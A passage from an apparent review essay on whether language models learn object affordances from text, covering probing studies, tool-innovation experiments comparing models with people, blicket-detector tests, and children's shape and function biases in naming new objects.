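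A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a study in which probes distinguished true statements from false ones best in the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B. Later layers can still produce a false answer, for instance because of biases in the training data. Similarly, a model could represent shirts as absorbent and still fail to choose the shirt.

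The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property. Towels and shirts are both household textiles, so a probe for textiles would pass the test above without detecting absorbency. Choosing the examples carefully helps, as does comparing the model with a simpler system. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) provides one such baseline using static word vectors, which represent each word as a single fixed list of numbers. If a probe works equally well on those vectors, its success is no evidence that the larger model has learned more than the associations they contain.

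A linear probe's failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by training both linear and non-linear probes to find the positions of objects. If the non-linear probes did much better, that would suggest that the model encodes position non-linearly.

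### Three links between objects, properties and actions

The most relevant study of this kind is Forbes, Holtzman and Choi's *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019). They started from the premise that a model trained on enough text can recover a great deal about objects, their properties and their affordances. They separately tested the links between objects and properties, objects and affordances, and affordances and properties. Choosing the shirt for drying depends on the last link, because one has to know that drying requires something absorbent. Writers seldom state such links. "She plugged in her robot" implies that the robot uses electricity, but few writers would add that.

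Forbes and colleagues collected two datasets. For the first, people judged from names alone whether each of 514 objects had each of 50 properties. For the second, people looked at photographs of 1,024 objects of 80 kinds, judged the same properties and chose the actions that came to mind from a list of 504 verbs. The researchers kept the three most common actions for each object and added three others as wrong answers.

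They then trained classifiers to decide whether two items go together, using representations from several models, including GloVe, a set of static word vectors. They tested the classifiers on kinds of object held out from training. For BERT, they adjusted the whole network during training, so its scores reflect what it could learn from the labelled examples as well as what it had learned from text.

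The table gives their results on the photographed objects as F1 scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of correct pairs that the model finds. The first three columns pool all decisions, and the last averages the scores for individual properties.

| | Object–property | Object–affordance | Affordance–property | Affordance–property, averaged by property |
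|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Most common answer | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Human expert | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The models did best at linking objects to affordances, scoring slightly above the human expert. But always giving the most common answer for each action scores 0.82, and BERT was not reliably better than GloVe. Forbes and colleagues defined an object's affordances as the actions that people take with it, such as wearing or lacing up boots. Identifying these actions is closer to recalling known uses than to inference, and they note that this is the only one of the three links that text states directly. If "dry" had been one of the wrong answers added for a shirt, a model would have lost marks for saying that a shirt can dry things.

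All the models did poorly at linking affordances to properties. Forbes and colleagues emphasise the scores averaged by category, on which BERT did no better than random guessing for properties and the human expert scored more than twice as high. They conclude that the models learn only associations that text states explicitly. However, the pooled scores are close, at 0.37 for BERT and 0.40 for the expert. The human scores come from only 50 examples per task, or about one for each property, so the human average by property is unreliable.

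The way the researchers built this test may also explain why it was hard for everybody. They had no direct judgements of which properties an action implies, so they paired actions and properties that belonged to the same photographed object. People pick up both cats and cups, so "pick up" goes with "is an animal" for one object but not for the other, and somebody who sees only the action and the property can't get both right. The low scores are evidence of a weakness in the models of 2019, but they don't measure it well.

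BERT predicted some properties perfectly and others not at all. It did best on functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and generally worse on perceptual ones, such as being smooth. Lam and colleagues' verb counts had a similar weakness.

Forbes and colleagues also found that BERT did no better on words that are common in text than on rare ones. They inferred that only new designs, not more data, would give models this ability, which now looks too pessimistic. GPT-3, a much larger model of the same broad design, separated the shirt from the glasses, which BERT did not. Comparing common and rare words within a single model also doesn't show what would happen if both the model and its training text grew.

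### From reading a model to changing it

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the directions found by linear probes are useful for this as well as for measurement. Researchers can steer a model by shifting its activity along such a direction. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) cites studies that found parts of networks corresponding to specific animals, time and the part-whole relation. It also cites experiments in which changing internal representations altered the output in targeted ways, which shows that the representations affect behaviour.

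*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) uses an intervention to study how models extend a property from a category to its members. For example, a model told that birds have some new property may infer that robins have it too. The study tries to find the part of the model's activity that encodes whether one thing is a kind of another. It then replaces that part's value with the value from a different input and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. The same method can test whether that part also responds to things that are similar but don't belong to the category.

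The models' answers were highly sensitive to category membership. Relying on categories is a sensible way to infer that an unfamiliar kind of towel will absorb water, but it helps less with the shirt, which isn't a kind of towel, or the thermos, which isn't a kind of iron.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) comes closer to affordances by looking for directions inside models that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. The direction from probable to improbable matches people's ratings of how likely events are better than it matches other features. The direction from improbable to impossible matters more for affordances, because drying one's feet with a shirt is unusual but drying them with glasses is impossible. This direction correlates with several features at once, including how likely the event is, how easily people can imagine it and whether the sentence is grammatical.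 According to the study, this makes it hard to interpret what separates possible from impossible events in the models.

The direction from impossible to inconceivable correlates with how easily people can imagine the event. Hu and colleagues had found that people rate the likelihood of both kinds of event near zero. A model that separates them must therefore represent more than how likely people think events are.

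A direct test would be to find a direction for absorbency, weaken it while a model reads about Erik, and see whether the model stops preferring the shirt but still treats it as clothing. No such experiment appears to have been published. *Reasoning about Affordances* says that the nature of models' causal knowledge needs further investigation, although their answers show that they have encoded an enormous amount about materials and shapes. Until someone runs this test, we can't tell from a model's correct choice of the shirt whether it made that choice because shirts absorb water.

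### A boundary near the size of the human body

Affordances also depend on the agent's body, so a model that learns them from text must learn something about bodies too. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues asked 528 people which of 24 objects, from small items to an aeroplane, afforded each of 14 actions. They calculated the percentage of people who thought each object afforded each action, then compared these percentages between objects to measure how similar the objects' affordances were.

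Objects of neighbouring sizes mostly had similar affordances, with correlations above 0.45. But the correlation fell to around zero between a group of objects averaging 77 cm across and one averaging 146 cm. People mainly said they could grasp, hold or throw the smaller objects and sit or stand on the larger ones. When new participants imagined being the size of a cat, the boundary moved to smaller objects. It seemed to move to larger objects for people who imagined being the size of an elephant, but that result was not statistically significant.

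Feng and colleagues then asked language models the questions, using the objects' names instead of pictures, and ran each model 20 times. The versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a dip in similarity at the same place as people did, but the older and smaller BERT and GPT-2 did not. The dip was modest. An overall test of its depth gave p = 0.046 for GPT-4 and p = 0.061 for GPT-3.5, compared with p = 0.015 for people. For both versions of ChatGPT, the fall in similarity at the boundary was statistically significant, but the rise on the other side was not.

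They suggest that ChatGPT may have inherited a "virtual body schema" from human language. As support, they mention that GPT-4, when asked what size a body built for it might be, gave about 168 cm. This is weak evidence, since an average human height is an obvious answer and 168 cm is above the range in which they found the boundary.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that people wrote the training text and that its descriptions of actions mainly concern typical human behaviour. The reviewer's concern was that the models' boundary might reflect the statistics of that text and so not be independent evidence that such a boundary exists. Feng and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that they had wanted to find out whether the boundary could emerge without direct experience of acting on objects, and added that the result doesn't show a human-like ability to represent affordances.

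The objection is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT as independent evidence of how affordances are organised. It is a much weaker objection to the view that text carries information about affordances, because it assumes that a model can learn the boundary from text. But a model could reproduce the boundary just by recalling that people throw balls and sit on beds, without relating an object's size to a person's body. Another reviewer noted that people would never say that aeroplanes can be grasped, and a model also needs very little knowledge to avoid that mistake.

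The cat and elephant conditions would be a better test, but Feng and colleagues report only human results for them. Much less text describes what a person the size of a cat could lift or sit on, so if a model moved the boundary to the right place, recall of ordinary human uses could not easily explain it.

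## The view that models repeat known uses but do not find new ones

A language model could learn a great deal about cloth and glass from text and still only pass on what people have already worked out. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) take this position in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They think it is a mistake to debate how intelligent models are, as if models were individual agents, and instead compare them to writing, print and libraries, "cultural technologies" that give people access to what others have found out.

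### Transmission and truth

Yiu and colleagues contrast passing on knowledge with seeking the truth. Transmission carries a belief or skill faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it fits the world. Children do this so readily that they copy even the steps in a demonstration that contribute nothing to the result. Truth-seeking processes, such as perception and causal learning, infer what in the world produced the evidence, and new evidence can overturn their conclusions. According to Yiu and colleagues, nothing in a language model's training is designed to seek the truth in this way. If people often wrote that glasses are good for drying feet, a model would learn to expect such sentences, but a child who tried it once would learn that glasses don't dry feet well.

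They draw a related contrast between imitation and innovation. Imitation, in their sense, includes both copying and small inferences from what is already known. For example, somebody who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches a shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation means working out, from causes and effects, an action that the person has never seen or heard described.

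Yiu and colleagues propose using models to find out which abilities need which process. If a model trained only on text has an ability, transmission alone can produce it, whereas an ability that models lack may require contact with the world. This makes their view testable, as long as its defenders don't call every success imitation.

Gopnik restated the view in 2025 in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, a *Science* article written with Farrell, Shalizi and Evans. In July 2026 she published an essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

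### A circle without a compass

Yiu and colleagues tested this idea by giving people and models problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, somebody has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Tracing round the bottom of the teapot gives a circle. The ruler goes with a compass but doesn't help, and the stove is irrelevant. In a separate part of the study, they asked which of the same objects would "go best" with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. They treat choosing the ruler in that task as imitation and choosing the teapot for the circle as innovation.

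The participants were 30 adults and 42 children aged three to seven. The children watched animations of the problems, and five language models read the problems as text. The order of the options affected the models' answers, so the researchers asked them each question six times, once in every possible order. The table gives the percentage of expected answers. Guessing would score 33%.

| | Associated object ("imitation") | Working substitute ("innovation") |
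|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse at finding a substitute than at spotting an association, whereas adults did better at finding a substitute. The best evidence for the view is the lowest score, which came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It found the working substitute far less often than it would have by guessing, so something must have drawn it to the wrong objects. Yiu and colleagues say models tended to choose the ruler again, as one would expect if they were following associations between words.

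The evidence against GPT-4 is much weaker. In *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, a conference abstract on the same study, Yiu and Gopnik (2023) had written that language models "did not near human-level performance". GPT-4 scored nearly 20 points below adults but only 9.3 below children. Yiu and colleagues report standard errors, which measure how much each score might vary by chance. Based on these, the gap between GPT-4 and children is about 1.75 times its own standard error, and researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they call a difference reliable. Children scored 10.5 points below adults, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and children, and nobody takes that as evidence that children can't innovate.

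The children also saw animations. Yiu and colleagues say that children in their ongoing work succeeded with text descriptions alone, but give no figures. They also leave open why GPT-4 did better than the other models. Its training included images and, at a later stage, human ratings of its answers, and either might have helped.

### Twenty new problems

In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) made the test harder and tried it on a newer model. They wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have seen the answers, and added a second tempting wrong answer to each. For example, someone who needs to keep warm without a jacket can choose curtains, an umbrella, boxer shorts or a bowl. The umbrella and the boxer shorts are associated with a jacket, but only the curtains would keep the whole body warm. A model that always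 chose an associated object would score zero, and guessing would score 25%.

One hundred people in Britain averaged 85.8%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when told to name only its choice, but 85.0% when told to assess each object separately before choosing. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7% across all settings. The close match between GPT-4o and people rests on only ten runs through the questions, and Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of one model are not like separate people.

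*Reasoning about Affordances*, a longer account of the work, includes a second experiment with 296 people and two more models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One group of people saw the original four options, a second group saw nine, and a third saw the original four as pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Step by step" means the model had to assess each option before choosing.

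| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 81.0 | not tested | 59.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |

The researchers had expected that going from four options to nine would substantially lower only the older models' scores, but GPT-4o's score also fell by about 10 points and people's by about 9. The similar drops suggest that GPT-4o's success with four options wasn't mostly due to luck or to eliminating wrong options. It still scored 8 points below people. GPT-4o might have done better with step-by-step answers, which the researchers didn't try with nine options because the answers would have been too long.

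GPT-4o scored almost the same when the problems were presented with pictures instead of words, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 28 points. Claude had answered three-quarters of the same problems correctly in words, so it must have known something relevant about the objects but had trouble recognising the pictures or connecting them with what it knew. Having it assess the options one at a time recovered less than half of the loss.

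The procedure may also have favoured people slightly. They answered all 20 problems in a row, so an alert participant could have noticed that the answer is never the object obviously associated with the missing tool, which leaves two candidates out of four. The models received each problem separately, so they could not use this pattern.

### The swimming cap and the ruler

Gjerde and colleagues think that these problems call for compositional reasoning, which means breaking a concept into parts and recombining them. In one problem, the task is to carry water without a glass, using a swimming cap, a plate, a fork or rubber bands. A glass is watertight, hollow, open at the top, rigid and transparent, but only the first three properties are needed to carry water. The plate is watertight but too shallow. The swimming cap has all three properties, although it looks nothing like a glass and people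 use it to keep water away from their hair.

GPT-4o chose the cap in all ten of its step-by-step answers, explaining in one that it could be turned over to make a container. GPT-3.5 chose it in only one of ten. In one answer, it noted that the cap is waterproof and can hold water, but called it impractical because people wear it on their heads. In another, it rejected the cap because its purpose is "to keep water out rather than hold it in", although the same rubber can do both, depending on which side the water is on.

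Psychologists call this kind of mistake functional fixedness, which is difficulty seeing a new use for an object whose usual use is known. Gjerde and colleagues found it repeatedly in the older models. When asked to replace a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose a wig, on the grounds that a wig isn't a cleaning tool. GPT-4o always chose the wig and compared its hair to bristles. For taking a hot cake out of the oven, Claude 3 Sonnet chose a saucepan lid over a beach towel in 14 of 15 answers, usually with the explanation that the lid would give a good grip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the towel and nearly always suggested folding it.

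These mistakes fit the view of Yiu and colleagues quite well as a description of the older models. GPT-3.5 had learned what a swimming cap is for and what it is made of, but its answer followed the known use. The newer models mostly avoided the mistake, and it is hard to see how better recall of known uses could explain this, since relying on the known use led to the mistake.

However, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both did very poorly on one problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife, using a ruler, a peeler, a whisk or an ashtray. The intended answer is the ruler, which 80% of people chose. Both models described the ruler as not sharp enough and tended to choose the peeler, even though they described it as less than ideal. Rulers aren't sharp, but a cucumber is soft enough for a thin, hard edge to cut through it. The models applied a general fact about rulers instead of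 comparing the ruler's edge with the softness of the cucumber.

*Reasoning about Affordances* suggests that such fine-grained knowledge may be hard to learn without handling the objects. That is plausible, because few people write about pushing rulers through vegetables, and a person who has pressed a blunt edge into something soft knows roughly how it gives way. But this is a single problem, and the peeler is an understandable answer because it has a blade. One in five people also failed to choose the ruler.

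### What a correct choice shows

GPT-4o's results count against the claim that models can only follow associations, but they don't settle whether it can innovate in the sense Yiu and colleagues mean. The 20 problems were new, but the general idea of improvising with household objects is not, and Gjerde and colleagues accept that it probably appears often in training data. They have since put the problems online, so a high score from a more recent model would be harder to interpret.

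Choosing an object from a list is also much easier than thinking of one. A person who has to carry water and has no glass must think of the swimming cap out of everything in the house, whereas the test lists the cap with three other objects and implies that one of the four will work. Scores drop when there are nine options, which shows that even a little more searching makes the problem harder for both people and models.

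A model's written explanation also need not be the cause of its choice. GPT-4o wrote about waterproof material and then chose the swimming cap, but it might have chosen the cap for other reasons and written an explanation to fit. Writing the explanation does seem to help. In the first experiment, step-by-step answers raised GPT-4o's score by about 12 points over one-word answers. In the second, where the ordinary prompt also left room for a longer answer, the gain was under 5 points, so part of the earlier benefit may have come from having space to write. Neither result identifies which words mattered. A more direct test would be to change "waterproof" to "full of holes" partway through GPT-4o's explanation and see whether it still chose the cap.

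A small trial with another model gives some reason for doubt. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 problems that required an unusual use of everyday objects. In one condition, they told it to list the available tools, break them into parts, infer the parts' physical properties and work out what those properties made possible. This is almost exactly the procedure that Gjerde and colleagues describe. A separate model rated the solutions as more creative and as covering more of the problem's constraints, but only marginally more correct. Evidently, a model can write out the steps of compositional reasoning and still get them wrong.

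People's explanations also call for caution. After the first experiment, 65% said that they had visualised the problems, 23% that they had reasoned about properties and 12% that they had used intuition. This fits Glenberg and Robertson's theory that people simulate actions, but the participants chose from a list afterwards and may not have known how they reached their answers.

### Finding a tool without a hint

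In the Alternative Uses Task, an established psychological test, participants list as many unusual uses as they can for an everyday object, such as a brick or a fork. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compares the 1,739 uses that 240 people listed for a brick with answers from 66 language models. Participants come up with uses themselves instead of choosing from a list, but they have no specific problem to solve, such as carrying water or drawing a circle. They can therefore suggest a use without establishing that it would do a particular job better than the alternatives.

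In practice, people often have to realise that a tool would help before they can look for one. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, study this step with a text game in which a model must open every door in a vault within a limited number of actions. It can search the doors repeatedly until it happens to have found all the keys. Or it can combine two kinds of fragment that turn up along the way into a machine that supplies any key it wants. The instructions never mention the machine, and random letters stand in for the names of things, so knowledge of real objects is no help. The researchers split a model's chance of winning, S, into parts:

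S = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the model ever holds the right fragments, R is the chance that it builds the machine once it holds them, and E is the chance that it wins once it has built the machine. G is the chance that it wins without building anything. Larger models generally won more often, but they were not necessarily better at discovering the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because its R was lower.

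A simpler experiment helps to explain this. The researchers asked models to do a long division and gave them between 4 and 20 unlabelled software tools, one of which would return the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model found the right tool 29% of the time and the largest only 2%. The largest model hardly ever tried the tools because it could usually do the division itself, which was sensible and doesn't show that it can't discover things. The largest Qwen3 model failed more clearly. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet found the tool only 6% of the time. When the researchers told it that one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which, it found the tool 85% of the time, so it had failed mostly because it didn't look.

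The tool innovation task always supplies that hint, because it states that the usual tool is missing and lists replacements. A model could therefore score as well as people on the task and still overlook the swimming cap when nobody had suggested looking for a container. The division experiment can't show how often this happens with physical objects, since its tools had no shape or material. The researchers also stopped the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from reasoning at length before acting, which may have made them less likely to explore.

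Qian and colleagues' main test combines searching a scene with judging objects' physical properties. Each of its 333 problems has a generated picture of a scene. A model can ask for a closer view of any object or part before naming the object it would use and the part of it that would do the task. The problems draw on the object descriptions behind *CreativityBench* (2026), a text-only test of repurposing. GPT-5.4 named the right object 43.5% of the time, and both the right object and part 19.2% of the time. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, got both right 24.0% of the time.

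The models failed partly because they searched too little. GPT-5.4 examined fewer than two objects per problem on average, and when it named the wrong part, it had examined the right one only 6% of the time. But the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B examined about five objects per problem and also scored 19.2%, so examining more objects isn't enough. Models did worse when several objects in a scene had similar uses, which suggests that they have a rough idea of what kind of object would work but struggle to compare the details.

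The models are probably better than these scores suggest, because each problem has only one accepted answer. In one problem, a metal hook is pressing into a painted bathroom wall and the user wants to protect the paint. The accepted answer is the rubber end pads of a shower-curtain rod. Qwen3-VL-8B chose a towel because it was soft, which counts as wrong. Rubber would stay in place better, but a folded towel would give some protection, and many people would choose it too.

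Training also raised a small Qwen model's score from 15.6% to 41.7%. Qian and colleagues trained it on about 24,500 examples from 868 other problems, which shared no objects or scenes with the test. The examples taught it to inspect candidates in order and to prefer explanations that matched the pictures. If finding new uses required a kind of contact with the world that these models can't have, more text and pictures should not have helped so much. A defender of Yiu and colleagues could answer that the training taught the model to imitate a method that people had devised.

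### Learning how an unfamiliar machine works

Yiu and colleagues' second line of evidence came from experiments with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough and sometimes it takes a combination. Since both the machine and the word are made up, nobody can answer from general knowledge. Four-year-olds who were free to play with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's tests and results to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, and the models failed to work out the rule. Some cited the team's own published articles as the source of their answers.

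That result largely does not hold for newer models. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also co-wrote, adults and models could run their own tests on a similar machine in a text game. Any set of the game's four objects might be the ones that matter, and the machine might need all the objects in that set or any one of them. With 16 possible sets and two possible rules, there are 32 hypotheses. A test only shows whether the machine turns on, so it can at best halve the list, and no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests.

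When the machine needed all the right objects at once, 34 of 51 adults identified both the objects and the rule. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 games, and the other five models in between 1 and 15. GPT-5 used about 10 tests in the games it won, and successful adults about 11. When any one of the right objects was enough, 48 of 51 adults succeeded, and GPT-5 succeeded every time. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still fall short of the best people, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

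The objects that worked varied from one game to the next, so GPT-5 can't have read which ones would work in a given game and had to test them to find out. It may well have learned from text how to run a good experiment, but most human scientists learn this from text too. This makes it difficult to neatly separate models that pass on existing knowledge from people who discover new things.

Other results from the same study support Yiu and colleagues' emphasis on acting. In the harder version, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests and only 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. Models can get the same kind of feedback in a text game, where four objects and a clear "on" or "off" make experiments easy. But a model would need a body or a good physical simulator to test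 whether a ruler will go through a cucumber.

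## Whether children extend names by shape or by function

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used made-up words like "blicket" and made-up objects to study what young children think a new name refers to. Their results bear on affordances because adults often name things for what they do rather than how they look. *A Mutually Facilitative Relationship Between Learning Names and Learning Concepts* (Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher, 2008) gives the example of a grandfather clock and a digital travel alarm, which look nothing alike but both show the time. A child who first hears "clock" in front of the grandfather clock could take it to mean tall things with a round face or things that tell the time, and either guess might work for a while.

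### The name-extension task

Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe (2023), in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, describe the usual procedure. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, called the standard, and says something like "Look, this is a *toma*!" She then shows the child three more objects, one with the standard's shape, one with its texture and one with its colour, and asks which is also a toma. Young children tend to choose the one with the same shape.

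In 1988, Landau, Smith and Jones reported that by about age two, children extended a new name to objects of the same shape rather than the same size or material. This tendency is called the shape bias. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith herself, concede that the first experiment was too small by today's standards. But they review 30 years of later work and conclude that the effect is robust, although it varies with the objects and the wording of the question.

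To test shape against function, the experimenter also shows the child what the standard does. The child's options then include an object that looks like the standard but can't perform its function, and another that performs the function but looks different. A child who extends the name to the second object shows a function bias.

*A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects* (Gentner, 1978) reported the first experiment of this kind, a decade before the shape bias had a name. Gentner pointed out that an everyday object's form is highly correlated with its normal use, so she built two objects, a "jiggy" and a "zimbo", that differed in both. The zimbo gave out jelly beans. After the children had played with both objects, she showed them a hybrid that looked like the jiggy but gave out jelly beans. The younger children took the jelly beans but called the hybrid a jiggy.

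### Shape as a learned habit

Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, ran the most detailed experiments supporting the view that children extend names by shape. One of their objects, the "warb", was a chicken-wire cylinder with three metal clips attached. Some children learned that the clips held pens, and others learned that the cylinder was for looking through, like a telescope. They then saw one test object with the same clips on a different base, and another with the same cylinder but different parts attached. The experimenter asked half of the 24 three-year-olds whether each test object was a warb, and the other half only whether it was like the first object. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers across all four objects in the experiment.

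| | Naming: same parts | Naming: same base | Likeness: same parts | Likeness: same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use depends on the parts | 88 | 23 | 79 | 30 |
| Use depends on the base | 75 | 30 | 35 | 75 |

Children judged likeness by the use they had seen, but they extended the name by the small attached parts, whichever use they had seen. Children in the naming group tried out the base's use on objects with the right base 90% of the time, so they had understood the demonstration, but they didn't call those objects by the name. Adults followed the use in both tasks.

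Smith and colleagues then mounted the same parts on much larger bases. Children now extended the names by the base, again regardless of use. They seem to have gone by whatever stood out, rather than by a settled belief that small parts are what matters in a gadget.

Smith and her colleagues propose that hearing "This is a ..." automatically directs a child's attention to certain features, because the child has attended to those features when hearing those words before. English-speaking children get plenty of practice with shape. Samuelson and Smith reported in 1999 that over 70% of a typical two-year-old's nouns are for things of similar shape. English-speaking children also use grammar as a cue. They tend to extend "a dax" by shape, and "some dax" by material when it refers to something that isn't solid.

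If children learn the bias from their nouns, it should depend on how many nouns they have learned, and it does. Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child says predicts the bias better than age does, and that the bias tends to appear as the child starts to learn nouns faster. *To Touch or Not to Touch*, Lorenz and Kucker's study of 336 children aged 17 to 30 months, reports that the bias also depends on opportunities to explore the objects.

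Teaching the bias directly is a stronger test than these correlations. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes a 2002 experiment in which 17-month-olds learned four new names over seven weeks of play. Objects with the same name had the same shape but different colours and materials. By the end, the infants also extended other new names by shape. According to Kucker and colleagues, the infants' noun vocabulary outside the laboratory grew faster too.

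Even a learner with no notion of function can acquire such a bias from its vocabulary. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) trained an artificial agent to find the object that an instruction named. After learning eight shape words and eight colour words, the agent extended new words by colour. It showed a clear shape bias only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. The agent's biases followed its vocabulary, as the learned account predicts. But it favoured colour after balanced training, so children may bring something to the task that the agent lacked.

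The shape bias also depends less on naming than the learned account suggests. *How specific is the shape bias?* found that three-year-olds chose by shape when asked for an object of the same kind, even when they heard no new name. This fits a more general belief that things of the same shape are usually the same kind of thing.

### When children name by function

Kemler Nelson and colleagues object that many of the studies in which children ignored function, including the 1996 experiments and a 1998 study by Landau, Smith and Jones, gave objects uses that explained little of their structure. For example, a chicken-wire cylinder is a strange thing to build for looking through. The function of most real artefacts explains their structure, as when a spoon has a bowl so that it can hold soup. If a demonstrated use leaves most of an object's structure unexplained, a child has little reason to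 believe that she has learned what the object is for, and it is sensible for her to rely on shape instead.

In *Principle-Based Inferences In Young Children's Categorization* (Kemler Nelson, Almasy and colleagues, 1995), children aged three to six practised one of two possible uses of a new object, then judged which other objects had the same name. Each test object could serve only one of the two uses, but nobody demonstrated this, so the children had to work it out from how the object looked. The objects they accepted depended systematically on the use they had practised. Shape alone can't explain this, because both groups practised with the same object and judged the same test objects. This experiment also comes closest to testing affordances, since the children inferred what an object could do from its visible structure.

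Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000), in *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions*, found the same preference much earlier. In three experiments, 112 two-year-olds learned names for objects whose visible structure had a simple causal connection to their function. The children extended the names by function despite having very little time with the objects, even when they had to discover the named object's function for themselves. They also did so when every test object had some function, so they were not just picking the only object that did anything.

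Kemler Nelson, Frankenfield and colleagues (2000) tested the complaint about arbitrary functions with four-year-olds in *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts*. The children extended a name by function more often when the function gave a plausible reason for the object's structure, and more often when they answered slowly. The researchers take slow answers to be thoughtful ones, which suggests that children can be drawn quickly to appearance but still judge by function when they think longer. In a third experiment, four-year-olds took function into account more when extending names than when judging similarity, the reverse of what Smith and colleagues had found with three-year-olds. The two studies used different objects and ages, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the later result is hard to reconcile with the idea that naming makes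 children ignore function.

According to *Conditions Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape*, children can also extend a name by function when they learn an object's current use, or merely a possible use, without being told what its maker intended. A possible use is an affordance rather than a function in the strict sense.

Gelaes and Thibaut (2006), in *The role of the structure of parts*, suggest why studies had disagreed for so long. Their object, the "puk", was a pole with a ring at one end and a container with small holes at the other. Some participants learned that the ring sorted balloons by size, since large ones wouldn't fit through it. Others learned that the container was for painting. Participants then saw pictures of single parts and decided whether each was a puk. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers when the pictured part could do the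 job they had learned.

| | Age 3 | Age 5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original working part, alone | 68 | 87 | 87 |
| Working part, altered in appearance | 39 | 70 | 87 |
| Different part that does the same job | 32 | 50 | 70 |

The three-year-olds did take function into account. They rejected the original part that had no role in the job 82% of the time, and they rejected look-alikes that couldn't do the job 79% of the time. But they accepted a working part reliably only if they could recognise it, and even for the unaltered part their score was just short of statistical significance. They also accepted an altered working part 79% of the time when the rest of the puk was still attached. At this age, then, children use function to decide which part of an object matters, but appearance limits how far they extend the name. Gelaes and Thibaut point out that the functional part was easy to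 recognise in the 1995 experiments, and that in some of the studies that favoured shape the two objects had no part in common.

Knowing what something is for also helps children remember its name. Kemler Nelson and colleagues taught 32 four-year-olds the names of four unfamiliar objects, among them a cherry pitter and a strap wrench. Some children saw what the objects did. The others heard an irrelevant fact instead, such as "I found this in a closet", and fitted each object to its outline on a board. Children who had seen the functions later produced 1.44 of the four names on average, compared with 0.69 for the others. Both groups did about equally well when they only had to point to the object the experimenter named.

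### Seven weeks of kivs and daxes

Even if two-year-olds can name by function, most children come to rely on shape first. One explanation is that function is too complicated for an infant, since it involves a person, an action, a tool and often a second object, and unfolds over time. Another is that shape, unlike function, is visible at once. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, reasoned that if function is too complicated, no amount of teaching should produce a function bias before age two.

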